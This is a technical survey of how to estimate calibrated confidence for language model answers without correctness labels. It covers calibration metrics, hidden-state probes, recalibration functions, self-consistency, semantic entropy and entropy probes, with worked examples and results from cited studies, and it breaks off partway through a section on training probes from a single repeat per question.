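# Calibrated confidence for language model answers without ground-truth labels: hidden-state and consistency methods, how to check them, and their limits

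## What a calibrated probability is and what labels are needed for

Confidence estimation for language models assigns each answer a number between 0 and 1 that a reader can treat as the probability that the answer is right. This is useful because the fluency of a model's text is a poor guide to its truth. With trustworthy probabilities, a hospital or a law firm could accept the answers that are probably right and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

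The standard way to produce a calibrated probability starts from answers that someone has already marked correct or incorrect. Each trusted mark is called a label. Labeling takes expert time, and there may be no labels at all for private documents, new products or forecasts that take months to resolve. Some research therefore tries to do without labels, mainly by using how often a model gives the same answer when someone runs it again and the activations the model computes while producing the answer.

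### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the answers given confidence p are correct. Of 100 answers given confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so whether a single answer is right or wrong can't show that 0.8 was the proper confidence for it. Calibration also depends on the questions, so an estimate can be calibrated on trivia and badly off on arithmetic.

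For language models, we must also choose what the probability refers to. Asked "What is the capital of France?", a model may output "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either exact string is not the probability of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates calibration over the next token (a word or piece of a word) from calibration over meanings, which treats all the ways of writing "Paris" as one answer and is what decisions mostly need.

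One example, with invented numbers, illustrates the measures throughout. A decision-support tool answers 1,000 questions and attaches one of three confidence values to each answer.

| Confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | −0.07 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Overall accuracy is 740/1,000 = 0.74. Mean confidence is (475 + 240 + 100)/1,000 = 0.815. The tool is overconfident at every level.

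Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, each group weighted by its size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075. This equals the difference between the two means, 0.815 − 0.74, because all three gaps have the same sign. If one group were overconfident and another underconfident, their errors would partly cancel in the difference between the means but not in the ECE. Real confidences rarely take only three values, so researchers sort them into bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used 12 bins with equal numbers of answers in each. Because binning methods differ, small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little, even before accounting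 for sampling error.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For a group with confidence c and accuracy a it comes to a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which rearranges to

a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains inside the group even when the confidence is exactly right. It shrinks only if the estimate sorts answers into groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. The three groups have Brier scores of 0.1105, 0.22 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 0.171. Miscalibration contributes only 0.006 of that, even though an ECE of 0.075 would matter a good deal to someone setting a threshold at 0.95.

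Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The tool in the example gets 0.72.

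Now replace its three confidences with a constant 0.74 for every question. Among answers at 0.74, exactly 74% are correct, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use the number to decide which of two answers to check first. The Brier score rises to 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, worse than that of the overconfident tool. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, include a forecaster of just this kind in their worked example: it gives every investment a 50% chance of doubling, and it is calibrated because half of them do. (Even this useless forecast is not free of labels. Somebody has to mark answers to find out that the base rate is 0.74.)

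Experiments show milder cases of good calibration with weaker ranking. Across 36 pairings of a reasoning model with a dataset, Zollo and colleagues got their lowest label-free ECE, 0.069, by recalibrating token probabilities, but the AUROC was only 0.647. Their score learned from hidden states had a slightly higher ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.708. A score that ranks answers well across questions can also rank answers to the same question poorly. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that scores with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Picking the best of several candidate answers depends on this within-question ranking.

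### Hidden states, probes and recalibration functions

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for that token, usually thousands of numbers long, called the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Earlier hidden states are intermediate results that can hold information that never appears in the text. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) estimated whether answers were correct from the hidden states at every eighth layer of five open models. Calibration was best around layers 16 to 24 and worse towards the end of the network.

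A probe is a small model that estimates a quantity from hidden states. Kale's probe is linear and computes P(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe means choosing w and b so that its outputs match known labels. Kale used 1,800 labelled examples per domain, 60% for training and 40% for testing. A few hundred labels can be far too few to determine thousands of weights, in which case the probe will fit chance patterns in its training set. To limit this, Kale compressed the hidden states before training, and Zollo and colleagues penalised large weights.

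A raw score can seldom be read as a probability, whatever its source. Recalibration converts the score to a probability using a function fitted on held-out data. Guo and colleagues compared several such functions, all of which need labels. They assumed that the held-out data and the later questions come from the same distribution.

Temperature scaling is the simplest. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities; temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one number T. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other and lowers the confidence. The user picks the T that gives the highest likelihood to the labels in the held-out set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, this one parameter cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. Since T leaves the order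 of the options alone, it never changes the answer, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling has this property. They also point to a trap. If the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1. A model that is right 95% of the time will get 20 out of 20 in about 36% of samples, so with a handful of labels this is a live possibility. Their simplest remedy is to forbid any T below 1. (The temperature that users set by hand to make sampled text more or less varied is the same operation, but no labels go into choosing it.)

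Platt scaling has two parameters, a and b. It takes the logit z of a yes-or-no prediction, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a confidence p, and outputs σ(az + b). The constant b matters in the example because the logit of 0.50 is zero, and dividing zero by a temperature leaves it at zero, so temperature scaling of the single confidence number could never bring the bottom group down to its true 0.45. Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.74 and b ≈ −0.20 gives about 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, which is nearly exact, though real data fit less neatly.

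Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a fixed formula. It chooses the one closest to the labels in squared error, on the sole condition that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. In the example, it would return the three groups' accuracies. If the middle group had been 90% correct, above the top group's 88%, it would have merged the two and assigned both 0.8875. This flexibility means it needs more labeled data. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression left the same 110-layer network with an ECE of 5.0%, although it beat temperature scaling on two sets of film reviews.

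None of these functions can improve how well the raw score ranks answers. After perfect recalibration, the example tool has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.165, but its AUROC is still 0.72.

### Three situations that all go by "without labels"

Labels can be used to train the score, fit the recalibration function and check the result. Papers on label-free methods use them only for checking, since they could not otherwise report an ECE. *BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), is typical. Its method uses no labels, but its evaluation uses correctness judgements from a language model, which the researchers checked against human ones. Someone who deploys the method on new questions has no labels to check the results against. It also matters which labels are missing, and "without labels" can describe at least three situations.

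In the strictest setting, there are no labels anywhere, so an assumption has to take their place. Tan and colleagues assume that a base model, trained only to predict text, is better calibrated than the same model after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. They run the assistant's answer through the base model and use the average probability of its tokens as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031, close to the 0.023 that temperature scaling achieved with labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it lowered the ECE from 0.453 to 0.246, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.046. The method helped on both benchmarks, but its confidence on Natural Questions was still unfit for most decisions, and nobody could have told the two cases apart without labels.

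Kong and colleagues correct a stronger forecaster's probabilities using a weaker reference that they assume is calibrated. In their investment example, the stronger forecaster gives 10% to half the cases and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%, while the reference gives 50% to every case. Because these averages differ, the two cannot both be calibrated. If the reference is calibrated, the smallest adequate change under squared error raises the stronger forecaster's probabilities to 20% and 80%. Kong and colleagues prove that this kind of correction reduces the expected loss whenever the reference is calibrated, with a weaker guarantee when it is only roughly calibrated. As evidence that the reference is calibrated, they suggest prior knowledge or a small diagnostic set, which needs labels.

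In a second situation, a team has labels only from other tasks. It might train a probe on public trivia, where answers are known, and use it on questions about its own contracts. This is ordinary supervised learning, but without the shared distribution that Guo and colleagues assumed. The difference between the fitting data and the data in use is called distribution shift. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a model calibrated on one domain may lose its calibration on another, by adapting the model on the new task with the frequencies of its own repeated answers. This method doesn't depend on labels from other tasks, but it does need an assumption about how an answer's frequency relates to its correctness.

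Last, a few labels from the task itself may be available. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents Calibformer, which uses 20 of them. Users often put labelled examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. Calibformer records the probabilities that the model assigns to each example before it reaches that example's label, and whether the top choice was right. A small separate network then turns this record into a confidence for the new question. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model not used in training the network, average ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% with randomly chosen examples. The network was trained on labels from ten other tasks, so the result depends on many labels from elsewhere as well as the few from the task itself. It also covers only classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list.

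Advice for one of these situations can be wrong for another. Twenty labels from the contracts are too few to train a probe from scratch but may be enough to detect gross overconfidence. With ten thousand labels from other data, you can train a good probe, but its calibration on the contracts would still be unknown.

### What each kind of access permits

The other constraint is how much of the model a user can see. A user who sees only text can sample the model repeatedly and compare answers, or ask it to state its confidence. They can also run the question and answer through a second, open model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. Using Gemma-3-4B-it as the second model, Zollo and colleagues got an ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.705, practically the same as with the answering model's own hidden states. All nine answering models in that experiment were open, so applying the result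 to closed commercial models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

A user with access to token probabilities can also average them over the answer or feed them to Calibformer. Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "True". *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes this probability as consistently better than stated confidence and trains models towards it, which also requires access to the weights. However, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tan and colleagues measured a higher ECE for the probability of "True" than for stated confidence on all five of their datasets.

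Reading hidden states requires a model whose weights the user can run, so Kale could test the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on the confidence they expressed in text. On the open models, the best probe after the answer had an ECE 0.17 lower than stated confidence on factual questions, 0.18 lower on logic and 0.06 lower on mathematics. Part of this improvement comes from labels rather than access to hidden states, because Kale fitted the probe to labelled answers but did not adjust the stated confidences. The probe's gains in AUROC, between 0.07 and 0.15, are better evidence that hidden states contain extra information, because recalibrating the stated confidence with an increasing function would not have changed its ranking of the answers.

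### The proxy gap

The tool from the 1,000-question example could get its confidences by sampling the model many times on each question and reporting how often a new sample gives the same answer. This probability is the answer's self-consistency. A new sample would then match 95% of the time for the 500 answers at 0.95, 80% of the time for those at 0.80, and 50% of the time for those at 0.50. The confidences would be perfectly calibrated to agreement, with an ECE of zero, but their ECE against correctness would still be 0.075.

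The proxy gap is the difference between accuracy and the label-free quantity used in its place, among answers with the same confidence. Here it is −0.07, −0.10 and −0.05. Zollo and colleagues state that self-consistency is not a probability of correctness, and they use the gap to bound how far a confidence fitted to agreement can differ from accuracy.

The size of the gap depends on the model. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that when base models answer in a word or a sentence, the share of samples giving the most common answer closely matches how often that answer is correct. The match is unreliable after post-training or when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Most tools people use run on post-trained models, and many also use such reasoning, so builders should expect a gap until they have evidence against one.

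More sampling will not supply that evidence. A second tool could have the same three agreement rates, true accuracies of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, and an unlabelled record identical to the first tool's. A thousand more samples per question would measure the agreement rates more precisely, but the builder still could not tell which of the two tools was running.

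## Scoring an answer by how often the model repeats it

Agreement between repeated answers is usually the first confidence estimate to try, because it requires only the model's text output and no labels. The idea is that a model will give a fact it has learned on nearly every run, but its guesses will vary if it hasn't learned the fact. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and they don't claim to detect errors that a model makes consistently.

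### From samples to a score

The user first samples M answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, which is close to the model's most likely output, and tried to predict whether that answer was correct.

The next step is to decide which answers mean the same thing. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, an exact match is enough once the formatting is uniform. For text, the usual method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, after finding that its judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments. Their program compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group, so ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all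 agree and 45 if they all differ, each in both directions.

Two scores can then be computed from the groups:

self-consistency of an answer = (number of other samples that match it) / (M − 1)

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of the M samples that fall in group c, and the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when all the samples fall in one group and ln M (2.30 nats for ten samples) when each falls in a different group.

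Suppose someone asks a model for the year of a treaty, and of ten sampled answers, seven are 1648, two are 1659 and one is 1713. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats. Each 1648 answer agrees with 6 of the other 9 samples, so its self-consistency is 0.67. The 1713 answer agrees with none of the other samples, so its self-consistency is 0.

Many papers would report 7/10 for the first answer. For instance, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) divides the size of the largest group by the number of samples. This counts the answer as agreeing with itself, which matters little with ten samples but a lot with two, where the score can never fall below 0.5. If the answer being scored was drawn separately from the ten samples, 7/10 is the right figure.

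Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities. It adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled texts in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The counting version above, which they call discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well and works with models that return only text.

### Why entropy is not a probability of being correct

Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers to a question are, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives. In the treaty example, it is 0.80 for both 1648 and 1713, while self-consistency at least gives the two answers different scores.

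Entropy and self-consistency can also rank questions in opposite orders. If another question splits the samples five and five, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69, lower than in the treaty example, so the question is more certain by that measure. But either answer agrees with only 4 of the other 9 samples, which makes the question clearly less certain by self-consistency.

Converting entropy to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a conversion that gives 1 at zero entropy, falls smoothly towards 0 and preserves the ranking of the questions, but many functions do this. For an entropy of 0.80, e^(−H) gives 0.45 and 1/(1 + H) gives 0.56, and the samples provide no basis for choosing between them. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy ranked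 the answers moderately well (AUROC 0.70), but its values were useless as probabilities (ECE 0.66).

Fitting the conversion to correctness would help, but it takes labels. Self-consistency needs no conversion, but the proxy gap remains.

### Choices that change the score

The number of samples limits precision. If the true agreement rate is 0.7, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, and one from five has a standard error of 0.20. A small number of samples can also miss rare alternative answers. When a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer on about 35% of such questions, and the measured entropy will be zero. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried between 5 and 40 samples with LLaMA-7B, an early open model. Discrimination improved up to about 15 samples and then levelled off.

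The agreement rate depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives three possible one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. These become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. The top answer's agreement rate falls from 0.91 to 0.52 even though the model's knowledge is the same, so a recalibration function fitted at one temperature may not work at another. For ranking, Chen and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply above temperature 1 and recommended a value between 0.1 and 1.

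Errors in matching answers change the score. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when a television service was launched, where some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. In the treaty example, if the two answers in the middle group were really rewordings of the main answer, the groups would be 9 and 1. Entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.33 and self-consistency would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. A matching rule that is too loose overstates agreement by counting a right and a wrong answer as the same. Tool builders should read a few dozen groupings before trusting any score computed from them. They don't need to know the right answers to do this.

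An answer can stay the same across repeated samples and still depend on how the question is worded, so some methods paraphrase the prompt. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested two of these methods by writing four paraphrases of each question and comparing the answers to all five versions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) instead presents the same table in four formats. With Llama-3.3-70B, agreement across formats gave an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75, the same as self-consistency and semantic entropy with five samples. Paraphrasing can slightly change what a question asks, in which case a different answer doesn't indicate uncertainty.

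Long answers are harder to score this way, because two accurate biographies of the same person can differ in every sentence if one covers family and the other career. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of an answer by how well further samples support it. Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the claim's score is the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. In a small test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

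For long scientific answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) separates writing the answer from a later step that maps it onto fixed answer options. It samples judgements about the options and uses the agreement among them as the confidence. This avoids matching long texts, but it only works where a list of options exists.

### Measuring the spread in hidden states

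Grouping by meaning is all or nothing: two answers either match or they don't. EigenScore, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, measures how far apart the answers are inside the model. For each of K sampled answers, it takes the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. It then computes the K × K covariance matrix Σ of these vectors and, from that,

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

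where I is the identity matrix, α is a small constant (0.001) and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. The eigenvalues measure how much the vectors vary along independent directions. If all the answers are the same, the vectors coincide, and only one eigenvalue is large. The others sit at the floor of 0.001 and pull the score down.

In one of the paper's examples, ten samples all named the Detroit Red Wings as the ice hockey team with the most Stanley Cups. The largest eigenvalue was 5.2 and the other nine were 0.001, so the score, using base-10 logarithms, was (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. The Red Wings answer is wrong, and ten identical correct answers to another question got the same score. When the samples disagreed about where the body best absorbs iron, with answers including the small intestine, the liver and fatty tissue, the score was −1.40. For these examples, Chen and colleagues used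 labels to set the cut-off between acceptable and suspect answers at −1.74.

On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.804 with LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.748 for a measure of word overlap between samples. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, it scored 0.827, slightly below the 0.836 for average token probability. The extra information in the hidden states seems to help most when answers are long enough to be worded in different ways. With LLaMA2-7B, Chen and colleagues also found that EigenScore scored higher than SelfCheckGPT, with 0.786 against 0.724 on CoQA and 0.744 against 0.691 on Natural Questions. EigenScore took about a tenth of the time because it doesn't need a second model to compare the texts.

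These gains were measured on small models released in 2022 and 2023, and the method requires access to the weights. Its output is an unbounded score whose scale depends on the model and layer, so it is even less like a probability than semantic entropy is.

### Estimating entropy from fewer samples

Counting gives zero entropy when two samples out of two agree and also when ten out of ten agree, although the second result is much stronger evidence. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, correct this with a Bayesian estimate. They start with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible shares of each meaning, and update it with the counts. If there are K possible meanings, N samples and c_j samples with meaning j, the expected entropy is

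ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ [(α + c_j)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

where α is now the strength of the prior and ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two agreeing samples give an expected entropy of 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47. More agreement keeps lowering the estimate, but it doesn't reach zero.

Two additions make this practical. The true number of meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 other prompts, which need many samples but no correctness labels, to learn how it varies. They also use the probability of each sampled text as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning, which makes even one sample informative. If the model gave the text "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the meaning "Paris" has at least that probability, so the entropy must be low.

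The estimate also comes with a variance, so the program can stop early on easy questions and keep sampling on hard ones. With this adaptive rule, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% of the samples that the original method needed to reach the same AUROC. They used three models and four datasets. Averaged over those twelve combinations, with the same number of samples for every question, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for counting. With five samples, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. The method is therefore worth its complexity mainly when each question gets only two or three samples. (Training a probe to predict agreement from hidden states is another way to save on sampling.)

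### Cheaper scores from a single answer

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to its own text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Most methods therefore average the log-probabilities, which in this example corresponds to 0.95 per token. Both scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to word it.

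P(True) usually means the probability a model assigns to "True" when it judges its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues' version also shows the model its other sampled answers and up to 20 examples already marked true or false, so as they ran it, P(True) needed labels and extra computation. The quality of P(True) varies a great deal between models. In the tests by Ciosek and colleagues, its mean AUROC over four datasets was 0.45 for Llama-2-7b-chat, which is worse than chance, and 0.73 for Mistral-Small-24B.

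The simplest prompt for stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, asks for reasoning, an answer and a confidence. Others ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, or for a full distribution that includes "none of the above" and sums to 1. Instead of asking for a number, one can also use a fixed table to convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into scores. Wang and Zhang warn that all of these may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty.

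A method called DiNCo asks a model how confident it is in alternative answers as well as its own. If the model gives 0.9 to one answer and 0.8 to another that contradicts it, the two numbers can't both be right, because they sum to more than 1. DiNCo divides the first by that sum, which lowers it to 0.53, and then averages the result with the self-consistency score.

### How the scores compare

The best-known evidence for semantic entropy is a study Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2024. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings,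 and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labels and final hidden states.

Two features of the design favoured semantic entropy. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. This probably raised the share of errors that were guesses, the kind that semantic entropy detects. The trained classifier was also a fairly weak baseline, because it had only 400 training questions per dataset to fit weights for thousands of activations. The study shows that meaning-level agreement beat the simple alternatives on the models of its time, but not that it beats a well-trained probe.

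Later work on non-reasoning use also favors self-consistency. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two models and found that self-consistency had better ECE, AUROC and Brier scores than stated confidence and token probability on every dataset. In the 2026 study of table questions, self-consistency with five samples had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.10 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.52 and 0.30 for stated confidence. P(True) did no better than stated confidence in that study, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 across several models.

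Results differ for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Del and colleagues tested three open models of this kind, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the model's stated confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer. Their combined score is the unweighted average of this stated confidence and self-consistency.

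| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

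A single stated confidence ranks answers about as well as agreement among five samples, except in mathematics. Self-consistency with five samples does roughly as well here as it did on the table questions. The main change is in stated confidence, which was near chance for Llama-3.3-70B but is useful here. The tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with short and with long reasoning, and found that agreement was the weaker signal after long reasoning. The model may be considering and discarding alternatives within a single chain of thought, so that fewer of them show up as different final answers.

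Stated confidence did better on average, but with eight samples self-consistency beat it on law questions (0.668 to 0.594) and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 to 0.817, on only 60 problems). Someone who used the average to choose a signal for a legal tool would have picked the worse one.

The most useful result for a builder is the combined score, an average of the agreement rate and the model's stated confidence. With two samples, it beats either signal alone with eight, and the exact weighting hardly matters. This must be partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another full chain of thought, so going from eight to two saves a lot of money. However, Del and colleagues measured only AUROC, because they considered neither signal's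 scale dependable. The combined score is not a probability, and it needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as one.

Wang and Zhang's benchmark from June 2026 is the broadest comparison of methods that use only a model's output. It tests 24 methods on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four datasets and five samples per question for methods that need repeated answers. No method was consistently the best. Methods that make the model compare candidate answers generally did well, and so did hybrids that combine several signals, which fits the finding on reasoning models. Wang and Zhang still had to set aside 50 questions from each dataset for tuning, which included converting raw uncertainty scores into confidences.

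## Training a probe on hidden states to predict agreement

Scoring answers by agreement takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times. With ten extra samples per question, a tool that handles 1,000 questions a day generates 10,000 extra answers a day. Developers can instead do the repeated sampling once, on a set of unlabelled questions, and use the results to train a probe that predicts agreement from a single answer. In daily use, the model then answers each question once, and the probe adds almost no computation.

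### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they generated one answer by always taking the most likely token, and stored its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the entropy by counting, as in the treaty example. They used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers.

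They tried the hidden state at the last token of the answer, which can reflect everything the model wrote, and the one at the last token of the question, which allows an estimate before the model writes anything. A tool could use that early estimate to redirect a doubtful question without generating an answer. Predictions of entropy from the question alone were only slightly worse than those made after the answer.

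Probes generally predicted better from later layers when answers were short, but more often did best with middle layers when answers were full sentences, perhaps because the last layers mostly determine the wording of the next token. For their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers. For Llama-2-7B, this meant fitting 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 weights to 2,000 examples, so they penalised large weights. A builder can choose layers without labels by checking which ones best predict entropy on held-out questions.

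Next, they split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They chose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's mean. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30, the threshold falls between 0.33 and 1.61. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

The probe is a logistic regression of the same form as Kale's, trained to output 1 for high-entropy questions and 0 for the rest. Its output is therefore the probability that samples would disagree a lot, not that the answer is wrong. Moving the entropy threshold used to label the questions would change the probe's output even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. Kossen and colleagues measured only AUROC, which measures ranking and not calibration.

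### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Alternatively, a probe can be trained on labels to predict correctness directly. Kossen and colleagues compared these correctness probes with entropy probes on four sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine and web searches. When tested on the task they were trained on, the two kinds of probe ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the correctness probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.020 above the entropy probes' to 0.028 below it. For Llama-2-7B, the correctness probes did better at most layers on three of the four tasks.

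The entropy probes did better on unseen tasks. When the researchers trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other three, the entropy probes scored higher in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. They may therefore be the better choice for a team whose only labels come from another task, even though they use no labels.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Entropy is a property of the model, and they found it easier to predict from hidden states than correctness, which also depends on facts about the world. A correctness probe may also learn patterns specific to its training set, such as which subjects the model is weak in. Both explanations are plausible, but the test of generalization was fairly mild, since all four tasks consist of factual questions with short answers. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and none writes long chains of reasoning.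 The entropy probes also ranked answers less accurately than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, though they require less computation.

On the biomedical questions, the probe for Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well even from early layers, but it could have done so just by recognising the type of question. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

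To test whether the probe's predictions track the model's uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and mean entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

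Researchers have also used this recipe for tasks other than question answering. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to code, where two programs count as the same answer if they behave the same way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for an agent that searches the web, taking the hidden states after the agent has processed the search results. High entropy at that point may come from thin or conflicting search results as well as from gaps in the model's knowledge.

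### Learning from one repeat per question

Training a semantic entropy probe on 2,000 questions takes 22,000 answers, which is a lot if each one is a long chain of reasoning. Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), can work with only two answers per training question and predicts self-consistency instead of entropy. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, derived its training target from repeated sampling, but the later version shows that a precise target for each question is unnecessary.

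The user starts with unlabelled questions like those the tool will receive. The model answers each question twice, independently, and the first answer is the anchor. The user records B = 1 if the second answer matches the anchor and B = 0 if it doesn't.

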